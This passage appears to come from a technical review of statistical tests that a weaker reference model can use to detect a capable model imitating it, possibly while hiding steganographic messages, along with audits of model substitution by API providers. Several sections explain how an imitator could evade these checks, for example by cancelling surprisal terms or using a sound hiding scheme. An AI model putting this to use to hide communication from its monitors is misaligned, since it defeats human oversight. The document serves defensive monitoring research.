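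### A gap that leaves surprisal unchanged

Against other errors, the terms in the mean of T can cancel. Keep P = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for "sunny", "cloudy" and "wet", but let the capable model never write "wet", so that Q = (1/2, 1/2, 0). Then

- the average surprisal under P is ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5 bits for both models' text;
- D(Q‖P) = ½·log₂ 1 + ½·log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits per token;
- H(Q) − H(P) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 bits.

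The mean of T is zero, although the gap is more than twice that of the original weather example. Under both distributions, half the tokens have a surprisal of 1 bit and half have 2 bits, so no test that uses only the surprisals can separate the two models, however long the text is.

Counting tokens reveals the difference quickly. The reference model produces 20 tokens without a "wet" with probability (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.003. Flagging every such run catches all of this capable model's texts and only about 0.3 per cent of the reference model's. A test on ranks also works if the software always breaks the tie between "cloudy" and "wet" the same way, because the third-ranked token never appears in the capable model's texts.

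A capable model that knows about the surprisal test can cause this cancellation deliberately by combining two changes: dropping rare tokens, which lowers the average surprisal, and raising the temperature, which increases it. The right proportions leave T near zero. Cancellation can also happen by accident if the model learned to imitate by minimising D(Q‖P), because the resulting low entropy offsets the divergence in T. Training on the teacher's text instead produces excess entropy, which adds to the divergence and makes the test more sensitive.

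### The training-free attribution test

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, analysed the surprisal test for full language models, where each token depends on all earlier ones. They attribute a text to model A if the absolute value of T is at most a chosen tolerance. They assume by default that A did not write the text, because they want to avoid falsely accusing a student or employee of using a banned model. A checker looking for impostors assumes by default that A did write it, so it raises a false alarm whenever the test fails to attribute A's own text to A.

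The bound on those false alarms requires no assumption about other possible authors. For a model with a vocabulary of K tokens, the probability that its own text gives |T| ≥ t, with both in nats, is at most

2·exp[−N·t² / (2c²·(ln K)²)],

for a text of N tokens and any t below c·ln K, where c is about 8.2. The bound falls exponentially with length, but halving the tolerance takes four times as much text. It is also very cautious. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a tolerance of a full nat per token, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent takes about 83,000 tokens.

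Radvand and colleagues get much better guarantees by limiting the effect of very improbable tokens. They raise any token probability below one in a thousand to one in a thousand, and add a correction that keeps the mean at zero for genuine text. If the other author's text shifts the mean by at least one nat per token, 506 tokens guarantee that both error rates are at most 1 per cent, and 726 guarantee at most 0.1 per cent. The required length grows with the inverse square of the shift, so a shift of a tenth of a nat needs about 50,000 tokens for the 1 per cent guarantee.

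To bound the other kind of error, in which an impostor passes as model A, Radvand and colleagues assume that D(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P), averaged over the text, differs from zero by more than a fixed amount. This assumption excludes the three-token example. They also give a sufficient condition, which is roughly that D(Q‖P) exceeds H(P). Since H(Q) cannot be negative, the sum is then always positive. In the weather example, the divergence would have to exceed 1.5 bits per token, about eight times its actual value, and a careful imitator's divergence would be far smaller than that.

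Their experiments compare humans with models, which are much easier to tell apart than a weak model and a capable one imitating it. They took 500 human texts from each of three collections (BBC news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and Reddit stories) and had three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters continue the first 30 tokens of each text, up to 300 tokens. With at most 1 per cent of human texts wrongly attributed to the model, the test detected 72 to 100 per cent of the model's own texts. In most cases, the detection rate levelled off after 30 to 150 tokens. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, the test, which subtracts the entropy, detected 72 to 96 per cent, while raw log-likelihood detected only 1 to 5 per cent at the same false-positive rate.

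Radvand and colleagues also tested an easier problem, in which the observer can compute the probabilities that every candidate model assigns to a text. They attributed each text to whichever of four language models gave it the lowest average surprisal. In six of eight combinations of model and text type, the test missed at most 4 per cent of the model's texts. In the other two, it missed 10 and 14 per cent of the texts by Llama 3, whose close relative Llama 2 was among the alternatives. A checker that could compute Q could use this test, but the reference model cannot compute Q.

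### Turning tokens back into random numbers

The surprisal test reduces each token to one number, so it cannot distinguish "cloudy" from "wet", but the probability integral transform can. If a continuous quantity X has cumulative distribution function F, then F(X) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains that we can therefore test whether data came from a given distribution by testing whether the transformed values are uniform.

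For tokens, the transform runs the sampler backwards: the checker takes each token and draws a random point in its interval (as before, 0 to ½ for "sunny", ½ to ¾ for "cloudy" and ¾ to 1 for "wet"). If the reference model wrote the text, the points are uniform and independent. If the capable model that never writes "wet" wrote it, no point lands above ¾, and points between ½ and ¾ are twice as common as they should be.

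The random draw within each interval adds noise unrelated to the text. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) removes this noise by averaging over all possible draws, which makes the test more powerful.

The points can be uniform even when the text does not follow P. Suppose the capable model strictly alternates between "sunny" and one of the other two tokens, choosing "cloudy" or "wet" at random. All three tokens occur with the right frequencies and the average surprisal is 1.5 bits, yet the gap is about 1 bit per token. Under P, the probability that 20 tokens alternate this way is about two in a million. *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility* (2024), which applies the transform to language models' tokens, warns about text whose values look nearly uniform but depend on one another, so it adds tests of independence.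 One test divides the values into groups of t and takes the largest in each group. If the values are independent and uniform, the largest is below x with probability xᵗ, and a standard test can compare the observed maxima with that formula.

The checker can also apply the transform to complete replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test for customers who suspect that an online service has replaced the model it advertises. For each prompt, the customer gets one reply from the service and generates many from her own copy of the advertised model. She scores every reply and records the percentile of the service's reply among her own, breaking ties at random. If the two models are the same, these percentiles are approximately uniform over many prompts. The Cramér–von Mises test measures their departure from uniformity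 by adding up squared differences between the sorted percentiles and evenly spaced values.

A checker can control this procedure's false-alarm rate with any score, without a theory of how the score behaves, because the reference model can always generate more text for comparison. The power to detect an impostor, however, depends on the score. Zhu and colleagues note that the test would be sensitive to every difference between the models if each distinct reply had its own score, but that such a score is generally impractical. They compared five candidate scores in 500 trials and chose the average logarithm of each token's rank in the model's predictions, which separated models better than log-likelihood did.

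In the three-token example, the average base-2 log-rank is 0.65 for the reference model and 0.5 for the capable model that omits "wet", so this score distinguishes the two models where surprisal fails. But it would miss a capable model that wrote "sunny" about 35 per cent of the time and "cloudy" the other 65 per cent, because the average log-rank would match the reference model's almost exactly. The surprisal test would catch that model, since the average surprisal would rise to about 1.65 bits.

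With three tokens, only P matches both averages. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and their probabilities change with every context, so a sender can depart from P in a huge number of ways without changing any of a handful of fixed scores. To detect more of these departures, the checker needs some idea of what Q looks like.

### Familiar detectors and their stand-ins

Detectors of machine-written text face a similar problem. They can compute the probability that a model would produce a text, but not the probability that a human would. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ideal score is the ratio of the first probability to the second. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* that many well-known detectors approximate this likelihood ratio, using different stand-ins for the missing human distribution. They also prove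 that, for a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly, the same ratio is asymptotically optimal for membership inference, the task of deciding whether a text was in the model's training data.

| Method | Score, in outline | Stand-in for the missing distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Difference between two models' log-probabilities for the text | A second language model |
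| Zlib | Log-probability relative to the text's compressed size | A general compression program |
| Binoculars | Log-probability relative to the cross-entropy between two models | A second language model's predictions |
| DetectGPT | Log-probability minus the average for slightly altered versions | The altered versions |
| Min-K%++ | Surprisal minus entropy, in standard deviations, for the least likely tokens | None |

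Min-K%++ essentially applies the surprisal test to the most surprising tokens. DetectGPT relies on slight rewrites lowering the probability of machine-written text more than that of human text.

Koike and colleagues tested seven membership inference methods, five methods for detecting machine text, and some simple baselines on both tasks. The methods' rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.7, and Binoculars ranked first on both. This is consistent with the tasks sharing an ideal score, but it does not show that the best methods are closest to that score. Zlib has the form of a ratio yet does poorly at detecting machine text, and Min-K%, which uses only the least likely tokens, is not a ratio. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover such methods and does not by itself imply similar rankings.

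The "Reference" method compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. A checker looking for a capable model's imitations can use the same comparison, but the second model should predict what the capable model writes, because a stand-in for human writing approximates the wrong distribution.

### Learning the missing alternative

Call the second predictor r. It can learn from the capable model's past outputs, and it gives a probability to every possible next token before that token appears. The checker multiplies the ratios token by token:

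M_n = [r(x₁)/P(x₁)] · [r(x₂)/P(x₂)] · … · [r(x_n)/P(x_n)],

where each probability takes the preceding tokens into account. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) interprets such a product as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against P. The gambler makes money when r predicts the tokens better than P does.

If the reference model wrote the text, the gambler cannot expect to profit. Whatever the earlier tokens were, the average of the next ratio is

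Σ P(x)·r(x)/P(x) = Σ r(x) ≤ 1,

with the sum over all tokens that P allows. A non-negative process that starts at 1 and never rises on average is called a test supermartingale. Ville's inequality limits how high it can go:

the probability under P that M_n ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

To prove this, let the gambler stop betting as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α. Stopping does not make any bet favourable, so her expected wealth after n tokens is still at most 1. If p is the probability that she has stopped by then, her expected wealth is also at least p/α, because she holds at least 1/α whenever she has stopped. So p/α ≤ 1, which means p ≤ α. This holds for every n, and so for a text of any length.

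An observer who accepts a 1 per cent risk of ever raising a false alarm can therefore watch M_n continuously and raise the alarm when it reaches 100. She can carry the product over from one reply to the next, stop whenever she likes, or ask for more text. Checking repeatedly with an ordinary fixed-length test would increase the risk of a false alarm. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out that the true risk is usually below α, because the product tends to jump past the threshold rather than land on it.

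Now suppose that the capable model wrote the text. The average change in the logarithm of M_n at each token is

average of log(r/P) = average of log(Q/P) − average of log(Q/r) = D(Q‖P) − D(Q‖r).

If this growth rate stays above some fixed positive amount, the product grows exponentially in the long run and the test eventually raises the alarm. If it is negative, the product tends towards zero. The test therefore works exactly when r predicts the capable model's text better than the reference model does. The observer can estimate the growth rate without knowing Q, because it equals the text's average surprisal under P minus its average surprisal under r.

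Growth is fastest when r equals Q, and the rate is then the imitation gap. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) notes that no test of this kind can grow faster. Replacing such products with another kind of sequential test would also gain little. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) cites a result that comparing a test supermartingale with 1/α is, in a formal sense, the only admissible method, so any other method can be improved. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows how to write such evidence against a single distribution as the wealth from a series of bets. In effect, a sequential test of P always involves some predictor r, even if its designer didn't intend one.

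The predictor's probabilities must add up to no more than one and must be fixed before the next token appears. *SLICE* (2026) warns that a ratio learned in other ways, such as from a classifier's output, generally loses the guarantee unless it is normalised.

### What learning costs

Learning Q takes extra text, as the example of the capable model that never writes "wet" shows. A predictor that used Q itself would give ratios of 1 for "sunny" and 2 for "cloudy", so the product would double with every "cloudy" and pass 100 at the seventh, after about 14 tokens. A predictor that has to estimate Q from the text can add a half to each token's count so far and divide by the total of these adjusted counts, so every token starts with a probability of one third. On a typical text its product passes 100 after about 24 tokens, whereas the surprisal test would never find the difference.

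*Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls* (2025) gives the penalty for having to learn the frequencies of m possible symbols, which is about ((m − 1)/2)·log n after n independent draws. The evidence grows in proportion to n, so it eventually outweighs the penalty. The penalty is much larger when each symbol depends on the one before. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) runs a separate learner for each possible preceding symbol, and each learner adds its own penalty. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion frequencies to learn for pairs alone, so counting is hopeless for language. The predictor has to generalise from one context to another, as a language model does.

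A natural choice of predictor is a copy of the reference model, fine-tuned on the capable model's past texts. Before any training, the copy equals P and the product stays at 1. The checker can score each new text before training on it, so every text is used for both testing and training. It can also run several predictors at once and average their products, because an average of test supermartingales is also a test supermartingale. With a thousand predictors, the average is at least a thousandth of the best product, so not knowing the best predictor in advance loses at most about 10 bits of evidence.

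*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses a related betting test to detect changes in a model's behaviour. It proves that the test eventually detects a change if the learner's expected growth does not shrink too quickly as data accumulate.

### What a weak checker can learn

To meet the condition on r, the predictor only has to improve on P. It does not have to be close to Q or write as well as the capable model. If the capable model slightly overuses certain words or sentence openings, even a small model can learn that. Suppose the imitation gap is 0.0144 bits per token, as in the last section's calculations, and a fine-tuned copy of the reference model closes a fifth of that gap. The product then grows by about 0.0029 bits per token and reaches 100 after roughly 2,300 tokens, compared with 460 for a perfect predictor.

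A weak predictor has more trouble detecting a difference that depends on a skill it lacks. Suppose the reference model narrows each sum in a text to two possible answers and gives each a probability of one half, while the capable model writes the correct answer 60 per cent of the time. The gap is 0.029 bits per sum. A predictor that is no better at arithmetic than the reference model also gives each answer one half, so its product of likelihood ratios stays at 1. A predictor with a calculator can give the correct answer a probability of 60 per cent, and its product can reach 100 after about 230 sums. A gap that depends on a secret key may be undetectable by any predictor with limited computing time.

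The predictor can come from outside, though, and the checker does not need to trust it. Ville's inequality holds for any r that fixes its probabilities in advance, however badly it predicts and whatever its purpose. The checker could therefore use a strong model as r, perhaps even a second copy of the capable model, without increasing the risk of false alarms. An uncooperative predictor could still make the test miss an imitation by predicting badly, so it is sensible to average its product with that of a trusted predictor.

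P is different, because the guarantee depends on P being exactly the right reference distribution. Suppose the reference model samples at a temperature of 0.39 and the checker computes P at a temperature of 1. A learning predictor will soon find the true frequencies in the weather example. The product will then grow by 0.189 bits per token on genuine text, increasing 100-fold in about 35 tokens. A checker that can learn any regular difference will also learn differences caused by its own mistakes about the prompt and the sampling settings, and it will count them as evidence of imitation.

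## How well such tests work on real models

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a capable model hide messages while imitating a weaker model that serves as the checker. In one of the two closest studies, *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026), models hid one bit in each output token while the quality of their text stayed within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces. The paper also proves that much larger messages could fit within the usual range of KL divergence. But many different models fall within that range, so text within it can still be easy to distinguish from the text of one particular reference model. The paper's detection method also uses the hiding model's internal layers, which a checker with only the text cannot access.

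*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) used a decoder trained on 1,500 innocent summaries from a base model to look for summaries with a hidden signal. The paper reports that its measure can detect every encoding tried. However, the encoded summaries did not always resemble the innocent ones. For one encoding, they were long and analytical, while the innocent summaries used for training were short bulleted lists.

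### The same question about a different suspect

Much more evidence comes from tests of whether companies serve the language models they advertise. Many companies sell access to a model by name and return only text, so a dishonest provider can answer with a cheaper model and keep the difference in cost. A customer with a trusted copy of the advertised model can check whether the provider's text follows that copy's distribution. The statistical problem is the same as the reference model's, with P as the advertised model's distribution and Q as the provider's.

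However, a substituted model usually writes as it always does, so most of these studies measure how well tests catch a model that isn't imitating anything. The substituted model is also usually weaker than the one it replaces. A provider may also substitute only some replies, which makes Q a mixture of genuine and substituted replies, whereas a capable imitator is more likely to leave a small error in every reply. The detection rates below are therefore probably higher than they would be for a careful imitator.

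### Comparing samples

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample comparison. The observer sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and needs only the replies, not their probabilities. She measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token, then checks whether replies from the same source are more similar than replies from different sources.

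With enough replies to one prompt, the resulting distance approaches

Σ (P_i(v) − Q_i(v))², summed over positions i and tokens v,

where P_i(v) and Q_i(v) are the probabilities that token v appears at position i. In the weather example it is 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64, or about 0.094, for each token. But the distance is zero whenever the frequencies at each position match, even if the tokens depend on one another in the wrong way. A model that strictly alternates "sunny" with one of the other two tokens would pass if it chose at random which to start with. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate all distributions, and chose it because it works well with small samples.

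In simulations, the observer collected 250 replies of up to 50 tokens, ten for each of 25 prompts, and accepted a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The median detection rate was 77.4 per cent when a model had a watermark or ran at reduced numerical precision. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

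Complete substitutions were easier to detect. The test caught every swap among 13 models except for pairs within Meta's Llama family. With up to 12,500 tokens, it distinguished the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from its 70-billion-parameter relative only 75 per cent of the time, although neither was imitating the other. A likelihood-ratio test would need only about 1,080 tokens to detect a gap of 0.01 nats per token with 1 per cent errors. The gap between the two Llama models is unknown, but a test that ignores probabilities probably discards much of the evidence. Gao and colleagues also compared characters instead of tokens so that they could test models with different vocabularies, which lost some sensitivity.

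They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Each check cost less than a dollar.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used much shorter replies. Language models are bad at random choices, as the coin-flip experiments showed, and each model has its own biases. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, one model answered 42 all 30 times, while another favoured 47. Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, usually 30 times each, and compared the frequencies of their answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 1.

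The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models. With all 40 questions and 15 answers to each, the error rate was 7.3 per cent at a threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. With only eight questions, or about 120 one-word answers, it was 10.6 per cent. This test also needs only samples, but the observer must be able to ask the suspect model her own questions, so a checker that receives only finished text cannot use it.

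### Scoring replies with the claimed model

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues ranks each suspect reply among fresh replies to the same prompt, using the reference model's probabilities. In each trial, the customer had 100 replies of up to 30 tokens from the suspect service and generated 100 of her own for every prompt. Zhu and colleagues ran the test at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, varied the share of substituted replies from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range.

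This average was about 0.89 when the service had secretly added instructions meant to override the model's safety training, and 0.86 in the worst such case. For models compressed to 4-bit precision, it was between 0.39 and 0.64. For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, it was 0.05, the score that random false alarms alone would produce, and for the third it was only 0.13. The test therefore detects a large change in behaviour but misses a small change that affects every token, which is the kind of error a careful imitator would make.

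Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, also score replies with the claimed model's probabilities, but they designed their test for providers that substitute only some replies. They begin with the surprisal test and divide each reply's total excess surprisal by its standard deviation:

z(T) = Σ [surprisal − entropy] / √(Σ variance of the surprisal).

All three quantities come from the claimed model at temperature T, and the sums run over the tokens of the reply. The test then uses the single temperature that brings the sum of the z-scores closest to zero. This corrects for differences in settings, such as an undocumented temperature, that shift all the replies together. It then counts the replies that still have a z-score above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

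Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest services, each offering one of two models, with 200 replies per check. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. They also built mixtures in which a tenth of the replies came from another model. For the main substitutes, the test detected 33 and 89 per cent of these mixtures when replies were limited to 30 tokens, and 69 and 100 per cent when the limit was 400 tokens. The median detection rate over all 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and reply length was 99 per cent.

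The exception was the previous release of one of the claimed models, served by its developer. With long replies, the test detected it at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the substitute produced 100 of the 400 replies. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect.

| Test | What the observer uses | Suspect text per check | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Samples only | 250 replies of up to 50 tokens | 5% | Median 77% for altered models; 75% for the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 |
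| Bruckner | Samples only, from chosen questions | 600 one-word answers | 7.3% | 92.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Likelihoods and 10,000 reference replies | 100 replies of up to 30 tokens | 5% | 39–64% for 4-bit versions, averaged over all shares of substitution |
| Mei and colleagues | Likelihoods only, once calibrated | 200 replies of up to 30 or 400 tokens | At most 6.9% | 33–100% when the main substitute writes a tenth of the replies |

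The detection rates are not directly comparable because the substitutes differ. Mei and colleagues did compare their test with adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, using the 30-token replies. Neither adapted test ever detected a 10 per cent substitution. But Mei and colleagues made the adaptations themselves, and they required every test to tolerate the same wide range of honest settings, which the other two tests were not designed to do.

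All four tests check only whether the text is statistically consistent with P. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts such tests with checks in which the observer and the service share the random seed. With a shared seed, the reference model's probabilities and the random numbers together determine each token, so the service has to run the reference model, or something almost identical, instead of just imitating its distribution.

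### Models in disguise

There is little direct evidence of how well these tests detect a model that is imitating another. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that weaker models tuned to resemble a larger related model passed model equality testing in 23 to 60 per cent of trials. The same models passed in 7 to 43 per cent of trials without tuning, and the genuine model passed in 97 to 100 per cent. Because these imitators had less capacity than their targets, the results provide little evidence of how well a larger model could imitate a smaller one.

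Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against an opponent who knows how it works. Bruckner considers such an opponent but runs no experiment. Bruckner argues that a model able to match another's answers to any everyday question would in effect be running that other model, so the substitution would save little money. This argument is reasonable for dishonest providers, but it does not apply to a capable model that imitates a weaker one to send messages, because such a model does not need to be cheaper than the one it imitates.

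The test by Mei and colleagues would be especially likely to miss an imitator whose errors are small and uniform. It would not flag Q in the original weather example, because Q is P at a temperature of about 0.39 and the test searches temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80. It would also miss the capable model that never writes "wet", because that model's excess surprisal already averages zero.

### The same weights, different probabilities

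Even two genuine copies of a model rarely give exactly the same probabilities. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the computer processes together. Storing the weights at a lower precision changes the results further.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model, affects the model's output. They ran five models on five popular engines, keeping each model's weights the same, and compared the results with a standard implementation. They always chose the most likely token, so random sampling could not cause differences. Until the texts diverged, most engines changed the top token's log-probability by less than 0.01 nats (root mean square).

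Such small changes can still alter a text completely, because one different token changes the context for everything after it. For one model, an engine's answers differed from the standard implementation's on 27 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, and the model's score on the set varied by 16.6 percentage points between engines. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings that users could correct.

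Answers can differ even when the imitation gap is small, because the checker scores each token in the context that actually precedes it. Suppose an engine raises the log-probability of "sunny" by 0.01 nats, from a probability of 0.5 to about 0.505, and lowers the probabilities of the other two tokens in proportion. The gap is then about 0.00005 nats per token, and the best possible test would need more than 200,000 tokens to detect it with 1 per cent error rates. If the increase were 0.1 nats, the gap would be about 0.0055 nats per token, and the test would need about 2,000 tokens.

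The smallest gap consistent with Meng's measurements on two related models was about 0.01 nats per token, roughly 200 times the gap that an error of 0.01 would produce, so rounding alone should not hide a difference of that size. The comparison is rough because Pape and colleagues measured the drift only for the top token, and errors on rarer tokens could matter more.

The other tests show similar limits. Gao and colleagues could hardly tell a model's 16-bit version from its 32-bit version. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on a different type of graphics processor, their test flagged it in 6 to 9 per cent of trials, close to the intended false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Bruckner found larger differences between companies that claimed to offer the same model, with a median distance of 0.23, compared with 0.14 for repeated samples from a single model. Ten of the 34 pairs of companies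 were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. Some of these companies may have altered the model, which could explain part of the variation.

Because of this variation, the honest hypothesis is a set of distributions, one for each acceptable combination of settings, hardware and software. Call the set C. The gap that counts as evidence is the distance to the nearest member,

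min D(Q‖P_c), over all c in C.

If Q is itself in the set, this gap is zero, and no amount of text can justify calling it a deviation.

Gao and colleagues allowed for both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions by flagging a service only if its replies differed significantly from each of them. The betting test in the last section can work the same way. The checker keeps a separate product of likelihood ratios for each P_c and raises the alarm only when all the products have reached 1/α. If the text follows one of these distributions, the product for that distribution has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α, so the probability of a false alarm is still at most α.

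Allowing for more honest settings reduces false accusations but weakens the test. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that penalise repetition, they flagged the model developer's own service in up to 27 per cent of checks. Including those settings lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent. In another comparison, they allowed for every honest temperature instead of first fitting one to the replies. The test then failed to detect any 10 per cent substitutions for three of the four combinations of claimed model and reply length.

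An organisation that runs its own reference model can keep the set much smaller than a customer can, because it can specify the prompt, sampling settings, engine and precision, and process one text at a time. Mei and colleagues get identical scores every time they repeat a check this way. Most of the remaining variation then comes from the sender's side, for instance if the capable model samples from an exact copy of the weights on different hardware.

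### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

So far, the checker has used the reference model's probabilities in a fixed statistical test. It could also ask the model whether a text looks suspicious. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) compares these two approaches in an experiment on hidden intentions.

Amram used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model available both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as an assistant, which was trained further. The assistant answered 300 everyday moral dilemmas four times each. In one condition, its hidden instructions gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to be helpful and harmless. In another, it had only its default instructions. Amram then removed answers that contained telltale words or that a judge model could distinguish from an ordinary assistant's.

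The base model scored each remaining answer twice. Before one scoring, it read a short description of an assistant that secretly wanted to harm the user; before the other, it read a neutral description. The evidence from an answer x to a question q is

log P(x | harmful description, q) − log P(x | neutral description, q),

and Amram added these values over 30 answers to different questions. To measure performance, Amram used the probability that a set of answers from the secretly harmful assistant scores higher than a set from the ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The base model scored 0.94. When Amram showed the assistant both sets of instructions and asked which had produced each answer, it scored 0.36, although it had written the answers itself. GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, scored 0.48 on the same task.

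The result also held between model families, but less strongly. The base version of Qwen2.5, a model from another developer, scored 0.82 on Olmo's answers. The assistant version of Qwen2.5 scored only 0.61, even though Amram gave it the exact hidden instructions and used its probabilities instead of asking it. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they learn from similar text, while later training varies more.

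Descriptions of unrelated preferences, such as a love of owls, did little to help the base model separate secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones. A description that mentioned a hidden intention without saying what it was worked as well as the specific one. But it also separated ordinary answers from those of an assistant told to show its love of owls, which had no hidden intention. Amram concludes that the general description mostly detects the presence of extra instructions. Comparing secret harm with secret friendship is a more specific test, and the base model scored 0.88 on it with matching descriptions.

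A model's probabilities can contain evidence that neither it nor a stronger model reports when asked, which is encouraging for a weaker checker. The added description turns the model into a new predictor (r in the last section) without any training. A checker could divide the reference model's probabilities under a suspicious description by its probabilities under the agreed prompt. Since the agreed prompt gives P exactly, the betting test's limit on false alarms would apply. Amram's neutral description, by contrast, only approximates the assistant's real instructions, and the resulting ratios overstated the strength of the evidence.

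The experiment does not show that a weaker model can expose a stronger one, because the base model was the same size as the assistant and, in the best results, was the model the assistant was trained from. The assistant's intentions came from instructions, not from training, and the method needs a list of possible intentions to compare. With six possible sets of instructions, the base model identified the right one from 30 answers only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

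The assistant was also not imitating the base model's distribution, and its answers contained no encrypted message. If a capable model's text follows P exactly, the ratio for any pair of descriptions behaves as it would on the reference model's own text. Against a less exact imitator, this method helps only if some description makes the reference model predict the imitator's text better than the agreed prompt does. Nobody appears to have tested whether such descriptions exist.

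## What a test result shows about hidden content

Every test described so far checks whether a text follows P, not whether it carries a message. A capable model that imitates the reference model as well as it can and hides nothing will still fail these tests if its estimate of P is poor. As explained earlier, running a sound stegosystem on the same estimate doesn't change the distribution of the model's text. An alarm is therefore evidence of imperfect imitation, whether or not there is a message, and a good enough imitation raises no alarm even if it carries one.

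### Two baselines

An observer can compare a text with what the reference model or an honest imitator would have written. Suppose the capable model's estimate of the weather forecast is ¾ for "sunny" and ⅛ each for "cloudy" and "wet", while P is still ½, ¼ and ¼. The following coupling hides an encrypted bit without changing the estimate's frequencies.

| | sunny | cloudy | wet | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
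| Bit 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bit 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |

The sender always writes "sunny" for a 0 and writes it half the time for a 1. A receiver who sees "cloudy" or "wet" knows that the bit was 1, and one who sees "sunny" knows that a 0 is twice as likely as a 1. On average, each token conveys 0.311 bits.

Now suppose the sender uses an early, cruder scheme that can produce only certain probabilities. The code is the same as before, with "sunny" for 0, "cloudy" for 10 and "wet" for 11. This scheme distorts the sender's estimate, but the resulting frequencies are ½, ¼ and ¼, which happen to equal P.

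| Source of the text | Gap from P | Gap from the honest imitator | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.208 bits | No |
| Imitator with the crude scheme | 0 | 0.208 bits | Yes |
| Honest imitator | 0.189 bits | 0 | No |
| Imitator with the sound scheme | 0.189 bits | 0 | Yes |

Even with unlimited text, an observer who made both comparisons could not tell which sources were hiding a message. In practice, she would also struggle to compare sources with the honest imitator, because she would need text from the capable model that she already knew contained no hidden messages.

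Security proofs nevertheless use the honest imitator as their baseline, and that choice also affects how researchers report divergences. Yan and colleagues describe two common measures. The step-level measure averages the divergence between the next-token distributions before and after hiding, so it can be zero no matter how far the model is from P. The text-level measure converts whole texts into vectors and compares those of innocent texts with those of stegotexts, assuming that both sets of vectors are normally distributed.

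*Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2024) puts both baselines into one inequality, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). With P as the reference distribution, it reads

√JSD(P, stegotext) ≤ √JSD(P, honest imitator) + √JSD(honest imitator, stegotext).

The paper uses natural text in place of P and a language model in place of the honest imitator. It assumes the language model is accurate enough that the first term on the right can be ignored. But when a capable model imitates a weaker one, that term is the imitation error, which is the only thing the reference model can detect if the scheme is sound. The inequality also gives only an upper limit on the left side. For the crude scheme, the left side is zero even though each term on the right is about 0.22.

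### What tolerance lets through

Suppose an organisation allows for an honest imitator's small errors by setting its test's threshold so that the imitator's text passes 99 per cent of the time. Text with a hidden message also passes 99 per cent of the time if the hiding scheme is perfectly secure relative to the imitator's estimate of the weaker model's output distribution. For any test, the alarm rates for the two kinds of text can differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions, which is zero here.

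A tight threshold doesn't limit the length of the message either. By the estimate above, a thousand tokens have about 1,061 bits of entropy, and a sender could in principle use all of them even if the organisation tolerates only a small gap.

How much a test result changes an observer's beliefs depends on how common each source of text is. Suppose that 90 per cent of texts come from the reference model, 8 per cent from honest imitators and 2 per cent from equally imperfect imitators that hide messages with a sound scheme. The observer's test flags 1 per cent of the reference model's texts and 80 per cent of the imitators'. An alarm then raises the probability of a message from 2 to 18 per cent. No test of the text could raise it above 20 per cent, because one in five imitated texts carries a message and nothing in the text shows which ones do. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 0.4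 per cent.

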